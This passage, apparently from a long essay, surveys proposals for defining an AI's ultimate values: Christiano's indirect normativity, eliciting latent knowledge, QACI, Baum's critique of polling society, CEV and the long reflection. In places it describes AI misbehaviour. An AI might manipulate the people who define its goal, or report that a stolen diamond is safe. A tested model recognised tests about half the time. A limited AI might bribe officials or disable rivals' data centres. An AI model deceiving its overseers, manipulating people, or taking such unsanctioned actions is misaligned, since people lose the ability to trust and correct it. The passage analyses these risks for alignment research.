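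Christiano took another difficulty more seriously. A very capable AI probably won't just score every possible action and pick the best. It will also have to decide what to think about, and how. A goal defined over possible worlds might be useful for organising such a system, and it isn't clear that a score for actions could replace it. Christiano considered this difficulty the best reason to study decision theory now, though he thought people might be able to leave the subject to an AI.

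The person can choose the AI's final decision theory, but the designers must supply one that is good enough to begin with. The AI can't decide whether to spend another hour predicting her answer by predicting what she would say about that hour, because it would first have to decide whether to spend time on that prediction, and so on. It therefore needs a rule from the outset for when to start and stop predicting. It also needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, which doesn't help an AI that doesn't know what *H* would conclude.

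### Could the AI influence the person?

The link between the AI's behaviour and *U* also creates a danger. When the person simulates the AI to see what it does, she is exposed to anything it says or does. The AI might adopt a policy of offering a brilliant shortcut to anyone who simulates it. If the shortcut led her to define *U* in a way that was easy to maximise, the AI would get a high score without doing any good. One early critic thought this might be an argument against indirect normativity in general.

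The reply is that the person should start out isolated from the AI. Nothing from the AI enters the definition, and she doesn't run a copy of it until she knows how to do so safely. On this view, running the AI too soon is the same kind of mistake as building any other dangerous AI inside the simulation. Christiano added that people in the simulation could watch the AI reasoning about them before deciding how to score it, and would have unlimited time to study it.

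But she can't stay sealed off forever, because then *U* wouldn't depend on what the AI does. Under this reply, she must therefore solve a hard problem in AI safety before she lets the AI in. That may be reasonable to ask of someone with unlimited resources, but the designers have to trust her not to be careless early on.

### An exact goal that the AI cannot use

Even an exact definition of *U* may not help an AI predict what would raise or lower it. Suppose the researchers delete the brain scans and keep only a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to reverse. The definition now begins with an instruction to search all possible files for the one with that code. *U* is still the same number, but an AI that can't reverse the hash can't tell from the definition that the file describes a human brain, so it has no reason to think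 that torturing people would lower *U*.

Real scans would be easier to interpret, but perhaps not easy enough for an AI with limited computing power. Christiano replied that the AI only has to notice that humans are good at predicting each other, and then copy their methods or ask them, rather than work everything out from the scans. A critic answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human to know what to ask.

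This objection is somewhat weaker now, because a language model trained on human writing can predict that most people would condemn torture. But the model would still have to connect such predictions to *U*. If it inferred that the shortest program fitting the record was a description of the universe, its predictions about people might be irrelevant to its goal.

### The 2021 revision

Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report about getting an AI to say honestly what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. The AI might know about the theft while the people watching the video do not. Training it to answer questions truthfully is difficult because it may learn to answer as a human watching the video would. It would then report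 that the diamond is safe, because the person it simulates would say so.

If researchers could solve this problem, they could define a goal by a chain of delegation. Suppose Ana is the AI's owner:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. Ana asks it about the people in them and picks the one she would most like to decide for her, *H₁*. This will usually be a version of herself from the next day, in a future where she is safe and has eaten.
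2. *H₁* picks *H₂* from the same set of futures. The AI predicts this choice, because *H₁* does not exist yet.
3. The chain continues for a long time, until it reaches a final delegate, *H_limit*.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts *H_limit* would like most.

Each person judges only what happens over a short period. Ana can't say today whether some alien form of life would have moral value, but she can tell whether tomorrow's Ana missed a meal. Later delegates may learn enough to answer the question about alien life.

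Christiano made the change because an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 definition, and because hypothetical people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions. The new version requires the AI to predict how ordinary people will react and how its own actions will affect the future, which a capable AI should be able to do anyway. It also drops the infinite computer and the search for a shortest program. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell her life from that of a person in the real world.

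The revision gives the AI useful work before it knows the final answer. It should keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf, and leave their options open. It can predict that distant generations would be unhappy to have no power, even if it doesn't know what they will want. The report assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, and that they reason sensibly about whom to trust. It also assumes that people will accept an AI that looks after basic needs, as people understand them today, until they have worked out what they want. The 2012 definition was meant to work without any moral starting point, even one this modest.

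Because the people in the chain live in the world that the AI acts on, the AI has more ways to influence them. It might find it simpler to make them easy to please than to help them. The report's remedy is to have people from one possible future judge another, so that the AI gains nothing by manipulating the people in the future being judged.

A separate remedy deals with manipulation that nobody notices. Suppose Ana watches a ten-second advertisement, and five years later decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She can't find anything wrong with her reasoning. But before watching, she would have been indifferent between hundreds of advertisements, and almost all the versions of her who watched another one think that devoting her life to paperclips is a bad idea. The AI should therefore give more weight to what she concludes across all the futures that looked equally good to her.

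This averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose breathing slightly unusual air slowly drives people mad, and nobody can tell. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, so averaging would make the mad conclusions count as correct. The report therefore favours conditions close to those humans have adapted to. This is sensible, but it is another commitment the designers make before the chain begins.

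A later delegate in the chain might realise that something went wrong years earlier, but she would have a selfish reason to say she is satisfied. If the AI used her complaint to choose a different past, she would never exist. Christiano admitted that it was unclear how to deal with this.

The whole revision depends on an AI that answers questions honestly. After the report came out, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to build one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but most submissions explored approaches the centre had already considered. In June 2026, Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) were still working on a precise statement of the problem, using diagrams that show how an AI's training environment relates to what it learns to report.

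### Questions and answers in a located world

Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal proposed a different successor to the 2012 definition, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI, pronounced "quashy"). QACI again defines the goal entirely in mathematics, but it starts from an event in the real world. Someone receives a file containing a question, works on it for a set interval, say a day, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.

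To define this, the AI considers mathematical descriptions of possible worlds and looks for the two files in them. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver", a function that splits a world *w* into a piece of data *q* and everything else, *r*. The carver also supplies ways to put other data in the same place and to find the corresponding data in other worlds. If *w′* is the world made from *r* and a new question *q′*, then QACI(*q′*) is the content of the answer file in *w′*. Most attempts to find the files will return garbage, but the hope is that the correct ones succeed often enough to outweigh it.

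In 2011, Christiano worried that the shortest model of a person might be a model of the universe. QACI makes use of this problem by starting with a model of the universe and finding the person inside it, so she has a body and ordinary surroundings.

A day is too short to settle ethics, but she can ask for another interval with a new question and pass her notes on, so that many short deliberations make up a long one. An error or a seductive idea could spread from one interval to the next, however. Someone in one of these simulated worlds might also build a hostile AI, which could write its own answer into the file. Copies of the person could check each other's work, but an AI able to corrupt one copy could probably corrupt them all.

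The designers still need a prior, now over possible worlds and over ways of finding the files. They must decide, for example, whether to describe worlds with ordinary programs or quantum ones. They might also count a world as ours only if it contains a copy of Wikipedia.

Leake and Persson present the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and say they believe it has "most critical details filled in". Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* also lists work on finding the files and on how an AI with such a goal would behave over time. Besides the formal goal, Orthogonal's plan requires an AI that takes a goal written in mathematics as its input and acts on it. Today's leading systems learn from examples and feedback, and have no place where a designer could insert the formula.

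## The case that designers must make ethical choices first

Every proposal so far requires someone to decide in advance whose mind to consult. CEV consults everyone now alive, while Christiano's 2012 definition needs one suitable person. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that such decisions are ethical, that designers can't avoid them, and that they can largely determine what an AI does. His argument covers any AI built to follow society's combined ethical views, including CEV and some "bottom-up" systems, which learn ethics from the people they deal with, much as children do.

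### Why designers might want a poll

Baum finds three justifications for polling. The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so a few programmers shouldn't impose their ethics on everyone else. The abstention justification is that designers who would rather not work through ethical questions can leave them to society. The wise crowd justification is that many people's combined views give better results than one person's.

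The wise crowd justification depends on what "better" means. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, a scale can show whether the average guess is closer than one farmer's. But if "better" is judged by the crowd's own combined values, the justification is circular, because the crowd is only agreeing with itself. To avoid this, a designer has to define "better" independently of the crowd, for example as less suffering. Whether crowds are good at reducing suffering is then a question of fact, which Baum leaves open. The designer could still use a poll to find out how to reduce suffering, but she would already have decided what the AI should value.

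Baum thinks the abstention justification fails outright, because designers can't run a poll without making ethical decisions about it. The procedural justification survives in a weaker form, since polling can reduce, but not eliminate, how much of their own ethics designers impose. Baum considers this weak support, but the reduction could be large. For example, a designer who decides only that children should count imposes much less than one who also decides how everyone should raise them.

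### Why the poll cannot choose its own starting rules

Baum's main premise is that society has many aggregate ethical views, not one. The view an AI finds depends on whose views count (standing), how they are identified (measurement) and how they are combined (aggregation). Baum gives the example of a self-driving car choosing its speed. Driving fast suits the passengers, while driving slowly saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. If the car learns its values from its passengers, nobody else has standing. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent with the car's programming, which would add up to a great deal of energy across all the world's cars. Even a single passenger may have two views, since some environmentalists drive fast, and the car will learn different values by watching her than by asking her.

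Baum argues that an AI can't work out who should count just by asking people, because it would first need to know whom to ask. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. If only men may vote on the question, the result depends on what men think of women, but letting women vote on it too assumes an answer. Measurement and aggregation raise the same problem, because any vote on how to count votes needs a way of counting. A later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum 2024), cites Prasad's name for this difficulty, the "democratic imposition problem". Designers want the process to get its legitimacy from following people's values, but they have to impose some values to set it up.

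The suffrage example also shows that a badly chosen electorate can correct itself, since the men eventually voted to include women. But they did so after women had spent decades campaigning from outside the electorate. A simulated electorate might never hear from those it leaves out, and some of them, such as cows and people not yet born, couldn't campaign anyway. So Baum has shown that designers must choose the first electorate, but not that their choice must be final.

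He concludes that designers should focus less on whether to poll and more on these choices, because they come up even without a poll. A designer who programs an AI to maximise welfare directly, for example, must still decide whether the welfare of future people counts. If it does, her self-driving cars may save energy, just as they might if future people had standing in a poll.

This conclusion goes too far, because the same mistake has different effects in the two designs. If the designer of the welfare-maximising AI wrongly leaves out cows, nothing in its goal will lead it to protect them, but if she leaves them out of a poll, the people polled can still decide that cows matter. The designs also differ when she includes cows, since maximising welfare requires knowing what makes a cow suffer, while polling requires knowing what a cow values.

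### The boundary problem

In democratic theory, the question of who should have standing is called the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan described the problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory could not resolve it.

The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whose 2005 paper Baum cites, defended a version of it. But Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. If a town votes on whether to dam a river, the farmers downstream will lose water only if the town votes yes. Goodin proposed including everyone any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

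That suits an AI that could take over the world, because its decisions would affect almost everyone, though it seems extravagant for a town council. The principle would also give a say to animals and future people, since such an AI would affect them too and could determine which future people ever exist. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to those who must obey the decision. It would probably exclude cows, which aren't expected to follow rules, but might include people born later under the AI's rule. To choose between these principles, designers must take an ethical position on why anyone deserves a vote.

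### Who might be left out

**Children.** About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, according to Baum. Countries don't let children vote because they lack the judgement to do it well. This reason is weaker for simulated people, since an AI could let a simulated child grow up before asking what she values. But the designers would then have to decide how she grows up. Baum thinks that excluding children may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. But young people also hold different opinions from their elders, such as tending to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, which could matter for a robot that enforces proper behaviour in public.

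Designers could exclude people who want to hurt others, much as some democracies take the vote from convicted criminals. But they would have to say who those people are, and Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over the centuries. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper suggests excluding desires instead of people. The AI first asks which of a person's desires he would want it to take into account. If Fred would not want his hatred of Steve to count, the AI could ignore the hatred and still include Fred.

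This doesn't help with someone who approves of his own cruelty, and nobody knows how many such people there are. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, an online essay, guesses that they are a small minority. It argues that even the worst rulers have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty, and that most of the evil they do comes from what it takes to hold power. If so, a simulated ruler with no power to defend might be fairly decent. But a man who has spent thirty years crushing his rivals may have come to enjoy cruelty, and he would then still want it when he no longer needed it.

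**Future generations.** People usually care less about future events than present ones, so Baum expects a poll of the living to give future generations little consideration. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. This matters a great deal because the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion more years, and the people who live in that time could vastly outnumber those alive today.

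Designers can't survey people who don't exist yet, so someone living would have to speak for them. The forum post *Age-Weighted Voting* observes that feminist men in the nineteenth century did best by campaigning for women's suffrage, because women could then represent their own interests. Future people can't vote, but the young will live alongside more of them than the old will. The post therefore suggests giving more weight to younger voters, in a country where the median voter is 47.5 years old. This might help with the next few decades, but it would do much less for the year 3000, because today's twenty-year-olds won't live to see it.

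The AI may also determine what kinds of beings the future contains. Baum cites a survey in which most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies. An AI that polls only humans might therefore prevent "posthumans", people whom technology has greatly changed, from existing. If the designers give posthumans standing, the AI must weigh their wish to exist against the humans' wish to stay as they are. This is Goodin's difficulty again, because posthumans will exist to benefit from the decision only if the AI decides in their favor.

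Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum worries that robots which learn their values only from humans could continue the violence of factory farming, or make it worse if they replace farmhands who feel some empathy and act on management's callousness instead. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, or might conclude that they should set them free. But animals can't answer a questionnaire. Designers could observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but would then have to make sweeping assumptions about what the results mean.

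*Moral Alignment* discusses Ronen Bar's proposal to align AI explicitly to benefit all sentient beings, which avoids that problem. Its author had previously assumed that animals would do well under an AI with human values, because humans care about them. Factory farms are some evidence against that assumption, but weak evidence about CEV, since people might care more about farm animals if they knew more and thought for longer. Bar's approach doesn't depend on whether they would, but it requires designers themselves to settle the moral status of animals.

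**AIs.** Baum discusses the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard's proposal to give legal standing to an AI that can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the good of a group. But an AI with standing could make a billion copies of itself, and if each copy had a vote, they would outvote everyone else in the poll. Baum compares excluding them to apartheid, in which South Africa's white minority kept the vote from the black majority. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AIs that deserve standing. Baum replies that this might rule out some of the most capable and useful AIs. A designer could instead give all the copies of an AI a single vote. But copies that lead different lives may come to disagree, and the designer would have to decide when they become separate voters.

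### Why stop at people now alive?

Arbital's article gives three reasons for extrapolating living humans rather than, for example, all mammals. First, giving mammals a vote from the start may be a mistake, and the designers may be unable to undo it. If people ought to care about mammals, the people polled will discover this on reflection and protect them anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might have terrible preferences, such as wanting to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Third, including animals would be unfair to other humans. Someone who loves animals can use her share of influence to protect them, but she has no right to impose that choice on everyone else in advance.

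The first reason assumes that the right way to test whether animals matter is to ask what living humans would conclude after reflection. The article even says that if people don't decide to include mammals, including them wasn't right. A defender of animals could object that humans benefit from how they treat animals and so shouldn't be the only judges. This objection has little force under Yudkowsky's account of ethics, because it equates what is right with what the speaker would want after full reflection. A designer who rejects that account has less reason to trust the test.

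The article admits that contributors to an AI project could also use the first two reasons to justify leaving out everyone else. They could say that strangers might have terrible preferences, and that if they ought to care about strangers, their own extrapolated volitions will reflect this. The article therefore relies mainly on the third reason, which rests on the idea of a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Everyone in the current political process is alive, and people can support the project, obstruct it, or be angry at being left out. Other mammals can't do any of this, and neither can the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". If the people polled want to include Szilard, they can do so later.

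By this reasoning, small children and uncontacted tribes shouldn't count either, since they have no power over an AI project. The article includes them because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. But the people of the next century will also be present in the future, and they are just as powerless. The article includes the tribes on grounds of decency and excludes everyone not now alive on grounds of political convenience, so it hasn't given a single principle that justifies where it draws the line.

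The commenter who listed rival weightings under the article doubts that any of them, including equal votes for the living, is a strong Schelling point. The commenter also considers whether AI will make the world so rich that nobody will need to fight over shares. That may be true of people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the world as a whole, and those preferences conflict because satisfying any of them takes resources. If one person wants distant planets left wild and another wants them full of cities, a larger economy won't satisfy both.

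The Schelling argument can hold even when there are rival options, because it only requires people to expect agreement on one option more than on the others. "Everyone alive gets one vote" is simpler than most alternatives and resembles elections that people already accept. That may make it a good way to avoid a fight, but it leaves out everyone who isn't alive now, as you would expect when only living people have to agree on it.

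### The selfish majority

The most difficult case for this boundary is the 90 per cent majority that would happily let people hurt artificial persons. Arbital's article calls this the "selfish bastards" problem, and argues that it defeats each of the contributors' reasons for giving everyone an equal vote:

- Fairness to the majority would be unfair to the victims.
- The contributors don't owe the majority anything for its support, because in this example the majority neither supported the project nor permitted it.
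- The contributors have no reason to defer to the poll as wiser than they are, because even their own extrapolated volitions reject its result.
- Bargaining wouldn't protect the victims, because the majority would gain so much from becoming God-Emperors that it could override even a strongly opposed minority.

The proposed remedy is the contributors' check, in which a veto leads to a second poll that excludes the parts of people that have no concern for others. To run this check, the AI would alter the simulated people. It would delete any worry that members of the public have about the contributors' veto, so that the veto can't influence the first result. It would also delete any thought the contributors have that the second poll, or a fresh start after a shutdown, might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. The AI would weight the contributors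 by their contribution, perhaps by some mixture of what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and the share of what they could have done that they actually did.

The article defends the second poll as poetic justice. Suppose Alice insists on including the part of her that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. The contributors can reply that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may unilaterally exclude that part of her. This is a good answer to Alice, but it doesn't settle which parts of people the AI should remove. The selfish majority might be considerate towards other humans and cruel only to artificial persons. Whether they show "no concern for others" depends on whether artificial persons count as others. If the designers don't count them, the second poll could give the same result as the first.

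So the check is itself a substructural value. The designers have to decide whether to include it before they see any results. A poll can run without a check, but then they must accept whatever it returns. If they include one, they also have to decide how to weigh a donor's money against an engineer's work, and what counts as too horrible. The check protects the victims only if the contributors are kinder than the majority, which the article assumes in its example.

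The contributors' power to veto a terrible result also weakens the case against giving animals a vote, because the AI could poll all mammals first and fall back on humans if the mammals vote to become God-Emperors. The article again answers that mammals aren't sponsoring the project and are unlikely to be angry at being left out. That gives the contributors a reason not to fear mammals, but it has no bearing on whether mammals deserve a vote.

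### Changing the people before the poll

Even a well-chosen electorate can be manipulated if someone can change who belongs to it. Baum (2024) imagines a person who wants an AI to adopt his ethical views and kills everyone who disagrees with them. If the AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, it will adopt the killer's views, because all the survivors share them. An AI designed this way could give people an incentive to kill their opponents.

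This kind of distortion has already happened. Baum points out that the genocide of Indigenous peoples leaves their values underrepresented in any poll of the living. He adds that someone could use the less violent method of forcibly assimilating rivals, who would survive but come to share that person's values. The designers themselves could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander by drawing the boundaries between groups of voters to favour one side. Few AIs that combine people's values existed when Baum wrote, and most of those were for research, so his evidence that people would do such things comes mainly from human politics.

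Simulating people with more knowledge and more time to think would help with some of these methods. If the survivors learned about the massacre and thought about it long enough, they might reject the killer's values. People who had lost their culture through forced assimilation might want it back once they knew what had happened. But the survivors' reflection wouldn't restore the votes of the dead. Arbital's observation that the dead can't complain is therefore a dangerous reason to exclude them, because it is also why the killer would benefit from killing them. The designers could count everyone who was alive on some date before anyone knew about the poll. This would remove the incentive to kill people for their votes, but it wouldn't compensate for earlier genocides, and the designers would have to decide how far back to go.

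Designers also can't simply forbid people to influence one another's values before the poll. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a way the person acting prefers. This includes teaching ethics, and he says his own paper may change some readers' values. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't get it from a poll, because people who have been taught to hate their neighbours may approve of the teaching.

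## Postponing the poll: limited AI first, and deliberation by real people

Baum's argument applies to designers whose AI will act on the result of a poll. They could postpone the choices he describes by building a different kind of AI first, as Yudkowsky recommends. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes CEV as a possible goal for a project's second AI. He says the first should probably be a "Task AGI", a generally intelligent system that carries out particular tasks for its operators and has no plan of its own for the future.

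### A limited AI first

Yudkowsky would postpone CEV mainly because he thinks it is too hard to get right the first time. An AI running it would pursue an open-ended mission without supervision, and every system it depends on would have to work too. If general AI is twenty years away or less, he thinks it wiser to have a limited AI perform one "pivotal act", a relatively simple task that removes the immediate danger. People would agree in advance to try CEV afterward.

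Suppose a company tells a limited AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. This task doesn't require settling whether animals matter, but it does require deciding whom the AI obeys, and the company has chosen itself over its government or the United Nations. Somebody also has to decide whether the AI may, for example, write to a minister's voters, bribe the minister, or disable a rival's data centre. These are ethical choices, but laws already cover many of them, and the operators can examine each plan before approving it.

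The operators must also be able to tell that the AI will stay within its limits. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour in tests that a model can recognise is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A successful pivotal act would leave its operators extremely powerful, and the postponed poll would happen only if they allowed it. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this problem. The people who agree on CEV today may not run the later AI, so he suggests setting up commitments, or checks and balances, now. The philosopher William MacAskill is more worried. In February 2026, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people who fear extinction want very few actors, perhaps only one, to hold power during the dangerous period. He doesn't think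 this view is insane, but he expects any single actor to have the wrong moral views even after reflection, partly because people who gain total power are often terrible, and partly because they no longer have equals who argue with them.

### The long reflection

Building a limited AI first leaves open who will work out humanity's ultimate values. MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, proposed that real people do it during a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what to do with its future before doing anything irreversible. Ord puts safety first in his book *The Precipice*, and in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that people will then "have room to breathe". Estimates of how long the reflection would last, collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, range from centuries to millions of years.

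In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim he calls viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future even if nobody in it knows yet what that future would be. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are.

The best argument for using real people is that they can reject the procedure. Suppose a poll asks how many chickens' lives are worth one human life. A member of a real assembly can call the question obscene, persuade half the room to walk out, and force the organisers to ask something else, while a simulated respondent in a fixed setting gives a number. Designers could let simulated people refuse to answer, but they would have to decide beforehand what effect a refusal would have, and the simulated people would have nobody to appeal to if the designers ignored it.

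Real people can also correct each other. *The Long (Self-)Correction* attributes much of society's moral progress to ideas spreading among people with different blind spots and argues that one person thinking in a room is very unlikely to find the ultimate theory of ethics. This is a serious objection to Christiano's 2012 definition, which relies on one simulated person with an unlimited computer. She can simulate companions to argue with, but she controls the computer they run on, so they aren't her equals.

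Predicting consent is also different from getting it. If someone correctly predicts that I would agree to sell my house, he still doesn't own it. If people's authority over their future works the same way, even a perfectly accurate poll wouldn't give an AI permission to act. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks only results matter, so it itself depends on a contested moral view.

A long reflection would also make it easier to include future generations. People born in 2300 could take part themselves, so nobody would have to guess what they would say. But earlier participants would still have influenced how many of them there are and what they learned at school, and animals would still need someone to speak for them.

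### What waiting still requires people to decide

MacAskill says viatopia leaves open how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, when to make the major decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through markets. These include Baum's questions about who counts and how to combine their views, and add a question about timing. MacAskill's provisional list of good conditions includes arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, which requires some view of what makes an argument better.

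He accepts a comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, where, as he recalls, about 40 people debated for three months and agreed on procedures that later generations could amend. But the delegates included no women and no enslaved people, and the country abolished slavery only after a civil war. So even when people can amend a procedure, they may take generations to correct a bad choice of participants, while those left out suffer terribly.

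Organisers also can't make real people reflect. MacAskill notes that few people today spend much time or money on ethical reflection, and that some who accept the arguments for vegetarianism or charity don't act on them. A religious believer might think it wrong even to consider another view, and future technology could help him avoid ever hearing one. A free society can't make its citizens hear every argument, as a simulated poll can with its respondents. MacAskill guesses that the outcome could be anywhere between agreement within large groups and a different view for each of the world's eight billion people. He puts more hope in trade between groups that still disagree.

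In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky wrote that people of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV even after deliberating for a long time. If he is right, people may need to become smarter first, and somebody would have to decide which changes to their minds count as improvements. The designers of a simulated poll face the same question, but they can test their answer on a simulated copy of a person.

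Deliberation by real people also needs a definition of manipulation from the start, because people will use AIs to help them think. In an excerpt from the February interview published by Wiblin (2026), MacAskill predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to AIs whose character a few companies determine. An AI that summarises a moral debate for ten million voters could change the result without lying, by choosing which argument to put first.

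If advanced AI could cure most diseases, a faster approach might save many people who would die during a long reflection. MacAskill accepts that there will be hard trade-offs between speed and safety, and he would give up some early benefits to avoid locking in a terrible future. But if everyone now alive were polled, they might choose the cures. Someone who postpones the poll to protect future generations has therefore already decided how much those generations matter.

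It is also unclear who could make everyone wait. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, but that a company that holds back for even a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's own rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says he now favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause. A pause may end on a set date, whereas a moratorium continues until society decides to lift it. A moratorium would need a way to check that everyone complies. Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by sawing bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them.

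Postponing the poll therefore still requires the choices that Baum describes, but spreads them over more people and more time. It also adds the decision to wait. The advantage is that people can reverse many of their mistakes, as long as nobody gains enough power to stop them.

### Would people accept a result they disagreed with?

A long reflection might fail if people accept only the answers they already hold. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, supervised by Beth Barnes, surveyed about 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample, which was not nationally representative, was sharply divided on moral questions. For example, about 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. More than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

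The respondents then rated seven ways of reaching "a good social policy": democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, asking friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. They rated each one in four situations:

1. The question gave no further details.
2. The policy was for a future society where everyone was well-meaning, well educated and much smarter than the smartest people today.
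3. The method was used in that society and reached the opposite of the respondent's own moral view.
4. It reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion in particular.

Average agreement rose in the second situation, then fell in the third and again in the fourth. But even when the result contradicted respondents' views on abortion, average agreement stayed positive for every method except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular choice overall.

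These are averages, so they don't show what share of people would defer, and a large minority might refuse. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also warn that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Most respondents expected each method to move society somewhat closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to like the method more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so that expectation probably doesn't explain all the support.

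The question was also easy to say yes to. Someone told that everyone in a future society is far wiser than she is may call its policy good out of modesty, but she might still refuse to obey a law she thought permitted murder. Two people can both support democracy while one imagines that only citizens vote and the other imagines that everyone on Earth does.

The same team later asked 1,000 Americans how to instruct a very capable AI acting as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. Respondents compared five sources of instructions: the company that made the AI, the values of its users, the preferences of a wide range of people, what the users would do after a very long time to think, and the AI's own judgement of what would be best for society. The AI's own judgement did best across the three roles, and leaving it to the company did very badly. Following users' values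 did well except for the government adviser.

The most popular instruction doesn't require a poll. An AI that follows it must already have some idea of what "best for society" means. People who disagree about abortion could all choose this instruction, each expecting the AI to share their own idea of what is best.

These surveys are modest evidence that people would resist an AI project less if it promised a fair process. They are weaker evidence about whether the process would be legitimate, meaning that it would have a right to decide. People can willingly defer to an authority that mistreats others, and all the respondents lived in the United States, though a powerful AI could affect everyone. Legitimacy also matters most to people who would refuse to defer, and mild agreement from the average respondent doesn't remove their objection.

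### Different rules for different AIs

Both the limited AI and the long reflection postpone finishing the search for ultimate values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping the search for a single set of values that every AI should serve. Instead, there would be many AIs, each following norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would help its user without pretending to know what is best for her when she faces a hard choice, and might refuse to help her hurt someone.

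They argue that developers already do something close to this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or true, rather than reporting what they want from life. Negotiated norms can also protect people whom a poll would outvote. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour it, but a norm could give copyright holders a veto.

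People who will never agree on how to rank every possible future can still agree that a car should stop at a red light. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think their approach suits the companies that build AI. A company has little incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, but it may accept shared rules if everyone benefits from them.

Someone must still decide who has a stake. The speed of Baum's self-driving car, for example, matters to people who will never ride in it. The negotiators also need a fair starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two standards: that everyone gains compared with a fair initial position, or that nobody could reasonably reject the result. They lean towards the second, though they don't examine the question in full. It requires that the result be justified to each person with a stake, not just that everyone benefit. An assistant that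 works with someone for years also needs a rule about which changes in her values it may encourage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree run separate AIs where this does little harm to others. They also suggest following the norms that people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This second suggestion is a small simulated poll, because the designers must decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation, what they know, and what each gets if it fails. It is safer than CEV because real people can object to a bad norm and have it changed, as drivers and pedestrians can with a speed limit. But if an AI became powerful enough to ignore their complaints, the only objections it had ever taken into account would be those of the imagined negotiators.

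## What is done to the simulated people before they answer

In a simulated poll, designers can change what the participants know, how long they think, what they are capable of and whom they talk to, whereas real drivers and pedestrians negotiate with whatever knowledge and patience they have. Philosophers call these changes idealisation. If designers could idealise people without deciding what counts as an improvement, the poll would need far fewer moral assumptions to begin with. They might also hope to avoid that decision by changing nothing and recording what people value today.

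### Asking people as they are

What people value today depends partly on how someone measures it. Economists use a discount rate to describe how much a person cares about the future. At a rate of *r* a year, a loss *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ times as much as the same loss now. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated people's rates by observing their behaviour or surveying them. The estimates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. A loss in a hundred years counts almost 490 times as much as the same loss today at the lowest of these rates, and counts for nothing at the highest.

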